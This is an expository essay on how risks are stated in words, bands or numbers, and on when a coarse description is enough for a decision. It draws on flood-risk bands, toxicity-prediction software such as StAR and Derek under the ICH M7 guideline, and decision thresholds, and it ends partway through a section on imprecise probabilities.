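# Qualitative, Weak-Quantitative and Quantitative Descriptions of Risk: When a Coarse Description Is Enough for a Decision

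## Three ways to state a risk and the information each needs

Risk assessment means working out what harm could happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Analysts state the result in words, as a rank or rough range, or as numerical probabilities and losses. Flood authorities, food-safety agencies, toxicologists and computer-security teams use all three. They often have little choice but to use a coarser description, because the data for a full numerical estimate may not exist or may cost more to gather than the decision is worth. Somebody still has to decide, so the practical question is how coarse a description can be and still be useful for the decision.

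A house buyer who looks up an address in England may find its river flood risk given as "low". The Environment Agency's *Risk of Flooding from Rivers and Sea* (2025) defines "low" as a chance of at least 0.1% but less than 1% in any year. The word by itself is a *qualitative characterisation*, a description in words or categories without numerical definitions. The range is a *weak-quantitative characterisation*, which gives an ordering, a rough range or an order of magnitude but no exact value. A *quantitative characterisation* gives numerical probabilities and losses, as single values or as distributions.

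For one such house, with invented figures, the quantitative form might list a shallow flood with a probability of 0.004 a year and damage of £20,000, a deeper one with 0.0015 and £60,000, and a severe one with 0.0005 and £150,000. The total chance of a flood is 0.006 a year, which is inside the "low" band. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, generalise such lists by defining risk as a set of triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. Adding up the probabilities, starting with the worst scenario, produces a risk curve. For this house, the curve shows an annual chance of 0.0005 of losing at least £150,000, 0.002 of losing at least £60,000 and 0.006 of losing at least £20,000.

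Multiplying each probability by its damage and adding the results reduces the curve to one number, an expected loss of £245 a year. Kaplan and Garrick warn against treating that number as the risk, because a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can have the same expected loss. Still, it is much more precise than an estimate based on the band. Someone who knew only the band, and that a flood would cost between £20,000 and £150,000, could say only that the expected loss was between £20 and £1,500 a year.

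A word such as "low" is much less useful on its own, because its meaning depends on who publishes it. The Environment Agency's *Flood zones and what they mean*, written for people planning new buildings, calls a river-flood chance between 0.1% and 1% "medium" and anything under 0.1% "low". These planning zones ignore flood defences, which the public map counts, so the hazard being described also differs. A glossary on the agency's consultation site calls the 0.1% to 1% zone "low". Scotland's flood maps, according to SEPA's *Likelihood of Flooding*, use "low" for a flood expected once in 1,000 years and "medium" for one expected once in 200.

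### Names for the middle form

Most fields call the middle form "semi-quantitative". The term "weak quantitative" comes from *Is There a Role for Qualitative Risk Assessment?* (Krause, Fox and Judson, 1995), a paper on predicting whether new chemicals cause cancer. The paper left open how a user should act on a weak quantitative description.

"Semi-quantitative" has at least three meanings. NIST's *Special Publication 800-30*, the US standards institute's 2012 guide to assessing risks to information systems, uses it for scores and bands whose meaning does not carry over to other settings. A score of 40 out of 100, for example, may mean nothing outside the assessment that produced it. *Semi-quantitative risk characterization*, a chapter of food-safety guidance from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives every label numerical limits, so "low" might mean a yearly probability between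 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Engineers Australia's *Semi-quantitative risk assessment* uses the term when one factor, such as likelihood, is a number and the other has only a description or a rank. The differences matter because an interval with defensible limits supports inferences that a bare score does not.

NIST's illustration shows how easy it is to read more into a score than its definition supports. It divides a scale of 0 to 100 into bins, including 36–70 and 71–85, and describes the difference between scores of 70 and 71 as relatively insignificant and the difference between 36 and 70 as significant. Both statements assume that a bigger gap in score means a bigger gap in risk, which the definition doesn't guarantee. The bins also conflict with these statements, because 70 and 71 get different labels while 36 and 70 get the same one.

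The Common Vulnerability Scoring System gives each software flaw a score up to 10 for its severity. According to the *User Guide* for version 3.1, nobody should use this score alone to assess risk, but people do read it as a risk. Merchants who process credit cards, for example, must show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. *Representing information*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of such flaws, describes a scheme that instead keeps inputs and outputs in words and rules out unjustified shifts to calculation.

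### What each form needs and permits

All three ways of stating a risk need a defined event and a time span. "A low chance of flooding" could refer to water in the garden or in the living room, this winter or over the life of a mortgage. Unless both the event and the time span are specified, no later observation can show the statement to be wrong. The more the user wants to do with the statement, the more information it needs beyond these two.

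| Form | Needs, besides a defined event and time span | Permits |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | Categories with clear definitions or examples | Sorting cases; coarse ranking if the categories have an order |
| Ranks or scores | A justified ordering | Ranking; comparison with a threshold only if the threshold has a known place in the order |
| Range or order of magnitude | Bounds the analyst can defend | Comparison with any threshold outside the range; upper and lower limits on expected loss and on sums |
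| Single probability and loss | Frequency data or a validated model | Comparison with any threshold; adding expected losses; weighing average benefit against cost |
| Distribution of losses | The same for every size of loss, and knowledge of how the risks depend on each other | The chance of a very large total loss |

A qualitative description of risk still needs evidence. FAO's *Qualitative risk characterization in risk assessment* lists a lack of data among the usual reasons for choosing the qualitative form, but states that every form of assessment requires data.

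At the other end of the table, the numbers come from models as much as from records. The Environment Agency's *Estimating potential economic costs of flooding* (2026) describes how the agency simulates floods from frequent to extremely rare, applies curves that relate water depth to damage for each type of property, and averages the results. The estimates are £1.1 billion a year for flooding of property from rivers and the sea and £1.2 billion for surface water. The agency calls them "naturally highly uncertain" because they combine the uncertainties in the input data, the flood modelling and the damage calculation. They are also hard to check against experience, because most places have no record of the rare floods that a national assessment depends on. The agency uses the estimates to plan investment but considers them unsuitable for setting an individual household's insurance premium.

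One reason to use numbers is that they can be added together, which is hard to do with verbal judgements. *Why quantify risks?*, an essay from the engineering consultancy DNV, gives the example of an offshore platform exposed to fire, explosion, structural failure and helicopter accidents. Expected losses can be added without knowing how the risks are related, but the chance of a large total loss depends on that relationship. Suppose two houses each have a 1% yearly chance of a £100,000 flood loss. The expected total is £2,000 a year however the floods are related, but the chance of losing both houses in one year is 1 in 10,000 if the floods are independent and 1 in 100 if the same flood always hits both. An insurer needs to know which case applies. According to the supplement to *A climate-conditioned catastrophe risk*, the 2004 version of England's national flood assessment left out correlations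 in flood depth between places, so it could yield average annual losses but not a curve showing the probabilities of different total losses.

An analyst weighing cost against benefit often wants the average. The Scottish Government's *Flood protection schemes* has appraisers calculate a scheme's benefit as the expected annual loss it averts. For the house above, a flood door that stopped only the shallow flood would save 0.004 × £20,000, or £80 a year. An appraiser couldn't calculate that figure from the word "low", and could only put limits on it from the band.

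### Why 4 is not twice 2

Whether arithmetic on scores means anything depends on the type of scale. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. The numbers on a *nominal* scale are only names, like those on football shirts, so any renumbering works as long as different things keep different numbers. An *ordinal* scale shows which of two items is greater but not by how much, so any renumbering that preserves the order works equally well. An *interval* scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has an arbitrary zero but equal steps, so differences can be compared. Only a *ratio* scale, such as length, has the true zero needed for "twice as much" to make sense.

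Suppose the Environment Agency's public flood bands are numbered from 1 ("very low") to 4 ("high", a chance of 3.3% a year or more). A house in band 4 is always more than 3.3 times as likely to flood as a house in band 2, and it can be 100 times as likely (10% against 0.1%). Dividing the band numbers would wrongly suggest that it is twice as likely.

Averaging band numbers can also mislead. Suppose one street has a house in band 1 and a house in band 4, for a mean of 2.5, while a second street has two houses in band 3, for a mean of 3. The second street looks worse. Changing the top band's number from 4 to 10 preserves the order but raises the first street's mean to 5.5, so the first street now looks worse. The underlying chances might be 0.05% and 10% in the first street and 2% for each house in the second, which would make the first street worse by a factor of about two and a half. Stevens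 conceded that averaging ordinal data often gives useful results, and attributed the error to how unequal the steps between ranks are. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using his scheme as a guide to which statistics are proper. Whichever view is right, averaging can rank the two streets wrongly when the steps are this unequal.

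An *order-of-magnitude scale*, in which each step multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor such as ten, allows some arithmetic. FAO gives a scheme in which a probability above 0.1 scores 1, one between 0.01 and 0.1 scores 2, and so on, so that adding scores approximates multiplying probabilities. For example, a 0.2 chance of eating contaminated food (score 1) and a 0.004 chance of then falling ill (score 3) multiply to 0.0008, which scores 4, the sum of the two scores. But probabilities of 0.5 and 0.003 also have scores that sum to 4, and their product is 0.0015, which scores 3. FAO describes this as overestimating the probability by one category, but the sum underestimates it, because a higher score means a smaller probability. Adding scores therefore either gives the right category or makes the risk look smaller than it is. Risk matrices, which rate each pair of a likelihood category and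 a severity category, have related problems.

### Size of the risk and strength of the evidence

People often use the same word, such as "probable" or "low", to describe both how big a risk is and how good the evidence for it is. Krause and colleagues faced this ambiguity when their program attached numbers to its predictions. A number could express the lifetime chance that an exposed person develops cancer, or the degree of belief that the chemical causes cancer at all. They thought only the degree of belief was realistic for an untested chemical.

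Ranking chemicals by strength of evidence can give a very different order from ranking them by size of risk. Suppose one chemical certainly causes cancer, but at ordinary exposures adds only 1 in 10 million to a person's lifetime risk. The evidence on a second chemical is thin, with a 10% chance that it causes cancer, but if it does, it adds 1 in 1,000. The second chemical's expected added risk is then 1 in 10,000, a thousand times that of the first, yet a list ordered by strength of evidence would put the first on top.

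The severity of an outcome can also affect the words people use for its probability. In FAO's example, people might call a 5% probability of diarrhoea "low" and a 10% probability of death "high", although the probabilities differ only by a factor of two. NIST suggests that analysts can also convey uncertainty through the form of the result, for instance by giving it in words or as a range. A reader who sees "moderate" then has to guess whether the risk is middling or the analyst did not know much.

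Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for how often something would happen over many trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge. Their fuller definition of risk is a family of curves, which can show, for example, 90% confidence that damage of a given size occurs no more than once in 200 years. Two houses might each have a best estimate of a 0.5% chance of flooding per year, one based on a long river record with a plausible range of 0.3% to 0.8%, the other on a crude map with a range of 0.05% to 5%. If the average over each range is also 0.5%, someone who must choose today and cares only about expected loss should treat the houses alike. The difference in evidence matters when deciding whether to pay for a survey first.

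### The decision threshold

What a description has to do for a decision depends on the *decision threshold*, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. The simplest case has an action that costs C and fully prevents a loss L. Acting costs C for certain. Not acting costs L with probability p, an expected loss of pL. So acting is better when

C < pL, that is, when p > C/L.

If the action costs C = £20,000 and the loss would be L = £1,000,000, the threshold probability for acting is 0.02. If the action prevents only half of the expected loss, the threshold rises to C/(0.5L), or 0.04. The rule weights every pound lost equally, but a household that the loss would ruin has reason to act at a lower probability.

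For a flood defence that lasts one year, the threshold is 0.02, or 2%. The "very low" and "low" flood bands lie wholly below it and the "high" band lies wholly above it, so a more exact figure within any of these bands would not change the decision. The "medium" band runs from 1% to 3.3%, which includes the threshold, so knowing that the risk is "medium" is not enough to make the decision. The same description can therefore be precise enough for one decision but not for another with a different threshold.

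The time span can reverse the decision. If the £20,000 buys a defence that lasts 20 years, the buyer needs the probability of at least one flood in that period. Assuming the same independent chance each year, the "low" band of 0.1% to 1% a year becomes 1.98% to 18.2% over 20 years, nearly all of it above the threshold. Discounting future losses would weaken the case for the defence somewhat, but a buyer who compared the yearly figure with the cost of a 20-year defence would turn down one that is probably worth buying.

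### Checking stated probabilities

When people make many forecasts, we can check their probabilities against what happened. *Calibration* means that events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, if a forecaster gives a 10% chance on 200 occasions, the event should happen on about 20 of them. Calibration alone is not enough, because someone who gives the long-run average every day can be well calibrated without ever distinguishing a dangerous day from a safe one.

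The *Brier score* rewards both. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. If a forecaster gives 0.8 to an event that happens and 0.3 to one that doesn't, the squared differences are 0.04 and 0.09, and the score is their average, 0.065. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

Squared differences make errors among small probabilities look negligible, and a lot of risk assessment deals with small probabilities. If an event's true probability is 0.01, a forecaster who always says 0.001 adds only 0.000081 to the average Brier score, less than a hundredth of what saying 0.6 adds when the true probability is 0.5. These errors are easier to see in *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1−p). In base ten, a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.01 has about −2 and 0.001 has about −3. On this scale,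 saying 0.001 instead of 0.01 is an error more than five times as large as saying 0.6 instead of 0.5. The error can change a decision. If a £5,000 measure would prevent a loss of £1,000,000, it is worth buying when the probability of the loss is above 0.005. Someone who relied on the 0.001 forecast would save the £5,000 but carry an expected loss of £10,000.

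## Toxicity predictions stated in words: a system in regulatory use

For most chemicals, nobody can produce a probability of cancer to check in this way. Krause and colleagues quote figures from John Adams's book *Risk* showing that, of more than five million known chemicals, only 7,000 had been tested for a link with cancer and only 30 had a definite link in humans. Researchers can't deliberately expose people to find out, so they usually give animals large doses and extrapolate from high doses to low ones and from animals to people.

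Estimates of risk at low doses can differ by a factor of thousands depending on the curve used to extrapolate. Suppose the highest dose in an experiment gives tumours to an extra 10% of rats. If the extra risk is proportional to the dose, half that dose will give tumours to an extra 5%. If it is proportional to the square of the dose, half the dose will give tumours to an extra 2.5%. In a group of 50 rats, the first curve predicts two or three extra rats with tumours and the second predicts about one, a difference too small for the experiment to detect. At a dose 10,000 times lower than the highest, closer to what people might encounter, the proportional curve gives an extra risk of 1 in 100,000 and the squared curve gives 1 in a billion.

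Krause and colleagues reproduce a graph of several such curves that were all fitted to the same data but differ by many orders of magnitude at low doses. They also cite the UK Department of Health's committee on carcinogenicity, which declined to support routine numerical risk assessment for chemicals that cause cancer. The committee objected that nobody had validated the models, that the data were often incomplete or unsuitable, and that the models were based more on mathematical assumptions than on biology.

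These are strong reasons to distrust a single number but weaker reasons to give up numbers altogether. Someone who would act only on a risk above 1 in 10,000 could decide not to act given a defensible range of 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. Krause and colleagues thought the spread was very often too wide for any numerical assessment to mean much. They wanted a program that would use numbers where the data justified them, rough ranges where the data were poorer, and words where the data supported neither.

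### How StAR chose a word

Their prototype was StAR, short for Standardised Argument Report. The user drew the structure of a chemical and could add facts such as which species would be exposed to it. The program searched the structure for any of the *structural alerts* on a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list, which are fragments of molecules that chemists associate with cancer. If it found one, a theorem prover looked for arguments for and against the hazard appearing in those circumstances. The program then picked a word to match the pattern of arguments and displayed it with the facts behind each argument.

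Arguments for a claim could support or confirm it, and arguments against it could oppose or exclude it. "Equivocal" meant that there was at least one argument on each side. Other patterns covered a claim that was confirmed but still had arguments against it, and a claim that was both confirmed and excluded, which is a contradiction.

*The use of expert systems for toxicology risk prediction* (Parsons and McBurney, 2003) gives examples of the program's predictions. The program classified a chemical with an epoxide group as a "probable human carcinogen" because epoxides tend to cause cancer directly, this one would pass easily into tissue, and the program found no reasons against the prediction. Another chemical contained an alert for a group of substances that cause cancer in rats and mice. The program classified it as "equivocal" because it had taken large doses to cause cancer in the animals,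 which made the extrapolation to people questionable.

A word chosen like this depends heavily on what is in the database. A case is "unopposed" if it rests on one weak, unanswered argument, but "equivocal" if it has ten strong arguments and one feeble objection. A little-studied chemical is more likely to be unopposed because nobody has looked for objections. Krause and colleagues allowed for patterns that compare the weight of the two sides, but in their demonstration "equivocal" required only that there be arguments on both sides.

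StAR also continued to display a risk after producing arguments against it. Many logical systems of the time dropped a conclusion once a counterargument defeated it. StAR's users could see the alert, the reasons for discounting it and the summary word, so they could disagree with the assessment.

### Belief and plausibility for aniline

The paper's main example is aniline, a chemical usually regarded as a carcinogen, with guinea pigs as the exposed species. StAR found an alert because aniline is an aromatic amine. The argument for a hazard was that aniline's *logP*, a measure of how readily it dissolves in fat rather than water, suggested easy absorption into fatty tissue. The argument against was that the animals were unlikely to convert it into a form that causes cancer directly. The result was "equivocal", but it would have been "improbable" if the logP had been below 2.0.

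Each word came with two numbers from Dempster–Shafer theory, which weighs evidence and can leave some of the weight uncommitted. *Belief* is the weight that supports the claim. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the weight against the claim, so it also includes the uncommitted weight.

| Result | Belief | Plausibility | Weight against | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocal | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
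| Improbable | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Both rows fit a simple calculation. Suppose the argument for the hazard has a 0.90 chance of being sound and the argument against has a 0.76 chance, independently of each other. They can't both be sound, so Dempster's rule discards that case, which has a probability of 0.90 × 0.76 = 0.684, and rescales the remaining 0.316. The cases left are:

- only the argument for is sound: 0.90 × 0.24 = 0.216
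- only the argument against is sound: 0.10 × 0.76 = 0.076
- neither is sound: 0.10 × 0.24 = 0.024

Belief is then 0.216/0.316, or 0.68, and plausibility is (0.216 + 0.024)/0.316, or 0.76. Without the supporting argument, belief is 0 and plausibility is 1 − 0.76 = 0.24, which matches the "improbable" result.

On these weights, the rule discards more than two thirds of the probability because the arguments conflict. The narrow gap between 0.68 and 0.76 could make the evidence look nearly settled, whereas "equivocal" shows that the arguments conflict. But the word fits almost any numbers. Belief would be 0.89 with weights of 0.90 for and 0.10 against, and 0.01 with the weights reversed, yet both results would be "equivocal". A user who has only the word therefore can't compare it with a decision threshold.

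The numbers don't solve this either, because Krause and colleagues chose them somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate the method. They also warned that the chemistry in their examples might be naive, and acknowledged that StAR still needed a decision rule to help its users act on a qualitative result. They meant the program to help decide which chemicals to investigate further, and didn't expect anyone to approve or ban a chemical based on its output alone. They described deciding what to investigate as a different type of decision from the choices between alternatives that decision theory usually covers.

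The difference is smaller than it sounds. Setting priorities requires only an order, which is easier to supply than a probability, but a laboratory with 100 candidates and money for only 20 tests still needs a cutoff. It also has to decide whether a weak argument with no objection should rank above a strong argument with one, which the patterns alone don't determine.

### From StAR to Derek

StAR modelled its alert-matching on DEREK, a program already under development at Lhasa, a not-for-profit company based around the University of Leeds. Parsons and McBurney report that an early test of DEREK on 250 chemicals correctly identified 98% of those that damaged DNA in a laboratory test and 70% of those that didn't, so it missed very few but raised many false alarms. StAR's results then went into DEREK's successor, Derek for Windows. The current version is Derek Nexus.

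*Using Argumentation for Absolute Reasoning about the Potential Toxicity of Chemicals* (Judson, Marchant and Vessey, 2003) illustrates the new reasoning model. The model can combine several arguments about the same claim, carry an argument along a chain of reasoning, and let one argument undercut another, which means it counts against the other's reasoning rather than its conclusion. The output is a level of likelihood stated in words. Lhasa's experts write the alerts and rules that lead to each level, so they can set a level to reflect a known problem with the evidence for a class of chemicals.

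Judson, Stalford and Vessey (2012) checked the levels against experimental results. Their seven datasets covered mutations in bacteria, chromosome damage, cancer and skin sensitisation. The table gives their pooled results, leaving out chemicals whose experiments were inconclusive.

| Level | When Derek gives it | Chemicals | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Reliable experiments show that this chemical is active | None in the datasets | – |
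| Probable | Most often, experiments show activity in a related species or strain | 502 | 97% |
| Plausible | Arguments for activity outweigh those against | 8,803 | 78% |
| Equivocal | The evidence doesn't favour either side | 501 | 51% |
| Doubted | The evidence points towards inactivity | 1 | 0% |
| Improbable | The evidence points more strongly towards inactivity | 18 | 11% |
| Impossible | The effect can't occur in this species, such as skin sensitisation in bacteria | None in the datasets | – |
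| Open ("nothing to report") | No evidence either way | 10,837 | 25% |

The share of active chemicals falls from "probable" to "plausible" to "equivocal", as it should, which is some evidence that words based on arguments can carry information about frequencies. "Doubted" and "improbable" are in the reverse of the expected order, but together they cover only 19 chemicals, too few to judge either level. The 97% for "probable" is weaker evidence of predictive ability than it appears, because most of those chemicals were already in Derek's database as active in a related species and the program was mainly looking them up.

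The meaning of a level also varied with the type of harm. Among "equivocal" chemicals, 64% were active for chromosome damage and 44% for cancer, although the cancer figure comes from only 16 chemicals. More than a quarter of all active chemicals (2,756) were rated "nothing to report", so that rating did not mean a chemical was safe.

Judson and colleagues summarise performance with a measure they call *veracity*. They assume that the seven levels should be evenly spaced, so that 83% of "probable" chemicals are active, 67% of "plausible" ones, 50% of "equivocal" ones and so on. If level i has n chemicals, of which a are active, and an ideal share R, then

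veracity = 1 − Σ|Rᵢnᵢ − aᵢ| / N,

where N is the total number of predictions. The datasets scored between 0.86 and 0.98. Nothing in the definition of "plausible" implies 67%, however, and the authors accept that the real spacing may be uneven. The measure also has the weakness of calibration on its own. If half the chemicals in a dataset are active, a program that calls every one of them "equivocal" gets a perfect score.

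### The rule for acting on an alert

Drug companies now use Derek under a guideline that does contain a decision rule. The guideline, usually called M7, is *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), from ICH, an international council that harmonises drug regulation. It covers the traces of other chemicals that manufacture or storage leaves in a medicine. The original 2014 version was the first international guideline to accept a computer prediction in place of a biological experiment on a question of human health, according to *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship*.

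The programs predict the result of the Ames test, in which researchers expose bacteria to a chemical and look for mutations. M7 calls for two complementary programs. One applies rules written by experts, as Derek does, and the other uses statistical patterns in past test results. If neither raises an alert, the company can treat the impurity like any ordinary one, and it falls into Class 5. If there is an alert but no test data and no similar tested compound that justifies dismissing it, the impurity falls into Class 3. The company must then either keep it below a limit or run an Ames test. A negative result overrules the alert, and a positive result confirms that the company must control the impurity.

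This process reduces Derek's scale of words to two outcomes. Foster, Fowkes and colleagues (2020), who work for Lhasa, count "equivocal" and everything above it as positive in *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions*. A reviewer can still use the finer distinctions to decide where to look, but they don't change the default action.

The response to an alert depends on the stakes. In early clinical trials with up to 14 days of dosing, ICH lets companies treat Class 3 impurities as non-mutagenic. For a medicine already on the market, an alert alone requires follow-up only if the structure belongs to one of a few exceptionally potent groups. The default limit also falls as treatment gets longer, from 120 micrograms a day for under a month to 1.5 for more than ten years. The same prediction can therefore lead to a test, a limit or no action, much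 as a decision threshold moves when the consequences of a wrong decision change.

The limit of 1.5 micrograms comes from the kind of calculation that the UK committee distrusted. The calculation starts from the dose that gives tumours to half the animals and draws a straight line down to the dose with a theoretical lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000, which is taken as acceptable. ICH calls this "a highly hypothetical concept" and thinks the real risk is probably much lower. The number is a poor estimate of the dose that carries that risk, but it can still serve as a limit because it only has to be low enough and a company can measure whether its product meets it.

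M7 also has a narrower scope than StAR did. Krause and colleagues asked about cancer and treated aniline as a suspect. *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results* (Amberg, Andaya and colleagues, 2018) describes an impurity that quickly breaks down into aniline and was put in Class 5 because aniline is negative in the Ames test. These conclusions are compatible because FDA's question-and-answer document *M7(R2) Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023) places carcinogens that are negative in the Ames test outside the guideline's scope. A Class 5 label therefore gives no information about cancer that arises in other ways.

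### How many mutagens get through

Amberg and colleagues collected Ames results and predictions for 15,886 chemicals from companies' private files. Most of these chemicals had not been used to build the programs, so this is a harder test than one on published data. Overall, 17% were mutagens. The table shows the percentage of mutagens for each pair of predictions. "Indeterminate" includes results such as "equivocal", and "out of domain" means the chemical is too unlike those used to build the program.

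| Rule-based program | Statistical: positive | Statistical: indeterminate | Statistical: out of domain | Statistical: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 59.7% | 50.6% | 36.2% | 37.5% |
| Indeterminate | 27.7% | 20.4% | 28.2% | 11.8% |
| Negative | 24.7% | 23.2% | 11.8% | 8.1% |

M7's default rule requires no action when both programs predict negative. Of the chemicals with two negative predictions, 8% were mutagens. The rule requires action when either program predicts positive, and in every group with a positive prediction, at least 25% of the chemicals were mutagens. For chemicals like these, the rule has the same effect as a decision threshold somewhere between 8% and 25%, although M7 contains no explicit threshold. This is cautious, since about 40% of the chemicals with two positive predictions were not mutagens.

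The 8% still amounts to many missed mutagens, because two negatives were by far the most common result. Of the 7,978 chemicals with two negatives, about 650 were mutagens. That is nearly 40% of all the mutagens among the chemicals for which both programs gave a clear positive or negative. Some of these may be errors in the Ames test rather than in the predictions, because Amberg and colleagues put the 8% in the same range as the rate at which repeated Ames tests disagree. The figures also describe the predictions before any expert review.

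Across all rows of the same data, about 51% of the chemicals with a positive rule-based result were mutagens, compared with 19% of those with an indeterminate result and 10% of those with a negative one. The 19% is close to the 17% for the whole collection. In the datasets that Judson and colleagues used, about half of all the chemicals were active, as were 51% of those rated "equivocal". In both collections, then, a chemical with an equivocal result was roughly as likely to be active as one picked at random. The comparison is approximate, because Amberg and colleagues combined Derek with another company's rule-based program. But it suggests that a user can't assign a probability to "equivocal" without knowing how common active chemicals are in the group being tested.

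Treating such a result as positive is still reasonable when a test is cheap and missing a mutagen could do serious harm. It may be wasteful when the group contains few mutagens. Amberg and colleagues warn that assuming the worst for every unclear result would add tests, raise costs and delay new medicines. Companies and regulators therefore usually consult an expert first.

### What expert review adds

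M7 allows experts to review any prediction, whether positive, negative or unclear. The expert might look at test results for similar chemicals, consider whether the molecule could react with DNA, or run another program. One kind of unclear result requires review or some other further assessment, because FDA does not accept an out-of-domain result from one of the two programs as enough for Class 5. According to figures that Amberg and colleagues cite, companies relied on expert knowledge for 70% of the impurities with such results in drugs approved in 2016 and 2017, and on testing or control for 21%.

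The largest study of these reviews is by Jayasekara and colleagues at the FDA, who examined 1,002 drug impurities in 2021. The agency ran Derek alongside two statistical programs. Lhasa Limited's *Is expert review an essential step when assessing mutagenic potential*, a summary by the company that sells Derek, reports that review overturned 26% of the default predictions. Reviewers downgraded 24% of the positive predictions but upgraded only 4.6% of the negative ones. They resolved 91% of the equivocal predictions.

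That last figure refers to the combined result of the programs. Derek itself gave 24 equivocal results, and reviewers resolved 17 of them (71%), 10 as positive and 7 as negative. By contrast, in an earlier FDA review of 519 impurities, which Amberg and colleagues describe, 61% of indeterminate predictions became negative and only 11% became positive. The 24 chemicals are too few to explain the difference. Still, they are a reason not to assume that an unclear result from Derek will usually prove harmless, and Lhasa Limited advises users to treat these results as positive until someone has reviewed them.

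The two FDA reviews differ even more on clear results. Reviewers downgraded 4.2% of positive predictions in the earlier review and 24% in the later one. The programs, the impurities and the reviewers' habits could all have changed in between. Whatever the reason, experts do not overturn the software's predictions at a stable rate.

How often reviewers overturn predictions also doesn't show how often the program is wrong. When a reviewer changes "positive" to "negative", only a laboratory result can show which was right. The 2021 study included an external check against known Ames results, but it covered only 36 chemicals. The reviewer and the program also draw on much of the same evidence. In the FDA study, common reasons for overturning a prediction were that the alert had different chemical surroundings in the program's supporting examples than in the impurity, or that those examples contained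 other alerts that the impurity lacked. These are often good reasons, but reviewers find them by rereading the program's own data.

Reviewers also consult the agency's past analyses, partly to keep their decisions consistent. Kruhlak (2022), in *Improving (Q)SAR Review with Structure-Data Files (SD Files)*, describes the FDA database they search, which covers about 35,000 chemical structures and holds toxicity data as well as past analyses. This makes the process fairer to companies, but it can also lead reviewers to repeat past mistakes. Reviewers also have no fixed procedure to follow. *Meeting report, ICH M7 relevant workshop*, on a 2016 meeting in Tokyo, notes a lack of scientific consensus on how experts should reach these judgements.

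A small exercise by Foster and colleagues tested accuracy more directly. The organisers of a 2019 workshop chose 20 chemicals that they expected to be hard for the programs to predict correctly, and the Lhasa team compared its predictions and reviews with experimental results for 17 of them. The two programs' combined predictions were right for 5 chemicals, wrong for 9 and unresolved for 3. After the team's review, 11 were right, 5 wrong and 1 unresolved. The improvement is encouraging, but the sample is tiny, the cases were deliberately hard, and the reviewers were experts in their own company's software.

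For one of these chemicals, the reasoning behind Derek's result was more useful than the result itself. Derek's result was "equivocal", while the statistical program predicted a negative with a confidence score that usually corresponds to about 75% accuracy. Given only these results, a reviewer might well have accepted the more confident one. But the explanations showed that Derek had found a group that can release formaldehyde, which reacts with DNA, and that the statistical program had no examples containing that group. The reviewers dismissed the negative prediction, and the experiment proved them right. Krause and colleagues had hoped for this kind of use when they insisted on showing the arguments.

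The three chemicals left out of the comparison were acid halides, which can react with a common laboratory solvent to form a different substance that causes mutations. The test result therefore depends on which solvent the laboratory uses, and Lhasa had set Derek's level to "equivocal" for this reason. In Lhasa's statistical program, the same word means that confidence is too low to make a prediction, and in an expert's conclusion it means that the review did not settle the question. A user who sees "equivocal" needs to know which meaning applies, because a better-designed test might help in Derek's case, and more data on similar chemicals might help in the other two.

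Years of use under M7 alone are not enough to show how well the rule works. Companies often discover a false alarm, because they run an Ames test and get a negative result, but they usually don't discover a missed mutagen, because an impurity in Class 5 needs no further test. Amberg and colleagues acknowledge a related bias in their own data, since companies have generally tested only the impurities that raised an alert. Measuring the misses would require testing a random sample of impurities that both programs and the reviewer had passed.

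The predictions also change over time. Hasselgren, Bercu and colleagues point out in *Management of pharmaceutical ICH M7 (Q)SAR predictions* that developers typically release new versions of the models every year, while a drug takes six or seven years to develop. An impurity predicted negative at the start may raise an alert by the time the company applies for approval. The company can run an Ames test or keep the impurity below the limit, so it never has to work out what probability "equivocal" stood for. No equally quick test exists for cancer in people, so someone worried about that would have to decide from the rough description itself.

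## What decision theory allows when a probability is known only roughly

A rough description is enough for a decision if every probability it allows leads to the same choice. The £20,000 flood defence, which lasts one year and prevents a £1,000,000 loss, is worth buying only if the probability of a flood that year is above 0.02. If "low" means 0.001 to 0.01, the whole range lies below that threshold, so a more exact figure is not worth paying for.

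If "low" means 0.001 to 0.05, the expected loss without the defence is between £1,000 and £50,000. The threshold lies within this range, so the label alone is not enough to make the choice.

Costs and losses are often as uncertain as the probability. Suppose the defence might cost between £15,000 and £25,000 and the flood might do between £500,000 and £2,000,000 of damage. The threshold could then be anywhere from 0.0075 to 0.05, so the narrower probability range of 0.001 to 0.01 is no longer certain to lie below it. With a probability of 0.01 and damage of £2,000,000, the expected loss is £20,000, which is more than the cheapest defence. The user therefore has to check combinations of extreme costs, losses and probabilities, not just the extreme probabilities.

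The bounds also have to apply to the specific case. If nine houses in a street each have a 0.1% chance of flooding and the tenth has a 5% chance, the street's average is 0.59%, well inside the narrower range, but the owner of the tenth house should still buy the defence. Surveying each house could be worth paying for, even though a better estimate of the street's average would not be.

### Rules for a range that straddles the threshold

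A set or interval of probabilities like this is an *imprecise probability*. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares many of the rules for making decisions with one.

The most cautious rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Buying the defence costs £20,000 whatever the probability, while going without has an expected loss of up to £50,000, so the householder buys. Only the highest probability in the range affects this choice. If the range were 0.001 to 0.021, the worst expected loss from going without would be £21,000 and the householder would still buy, even though going without would have the lower expected loss at almost every probability in the range.

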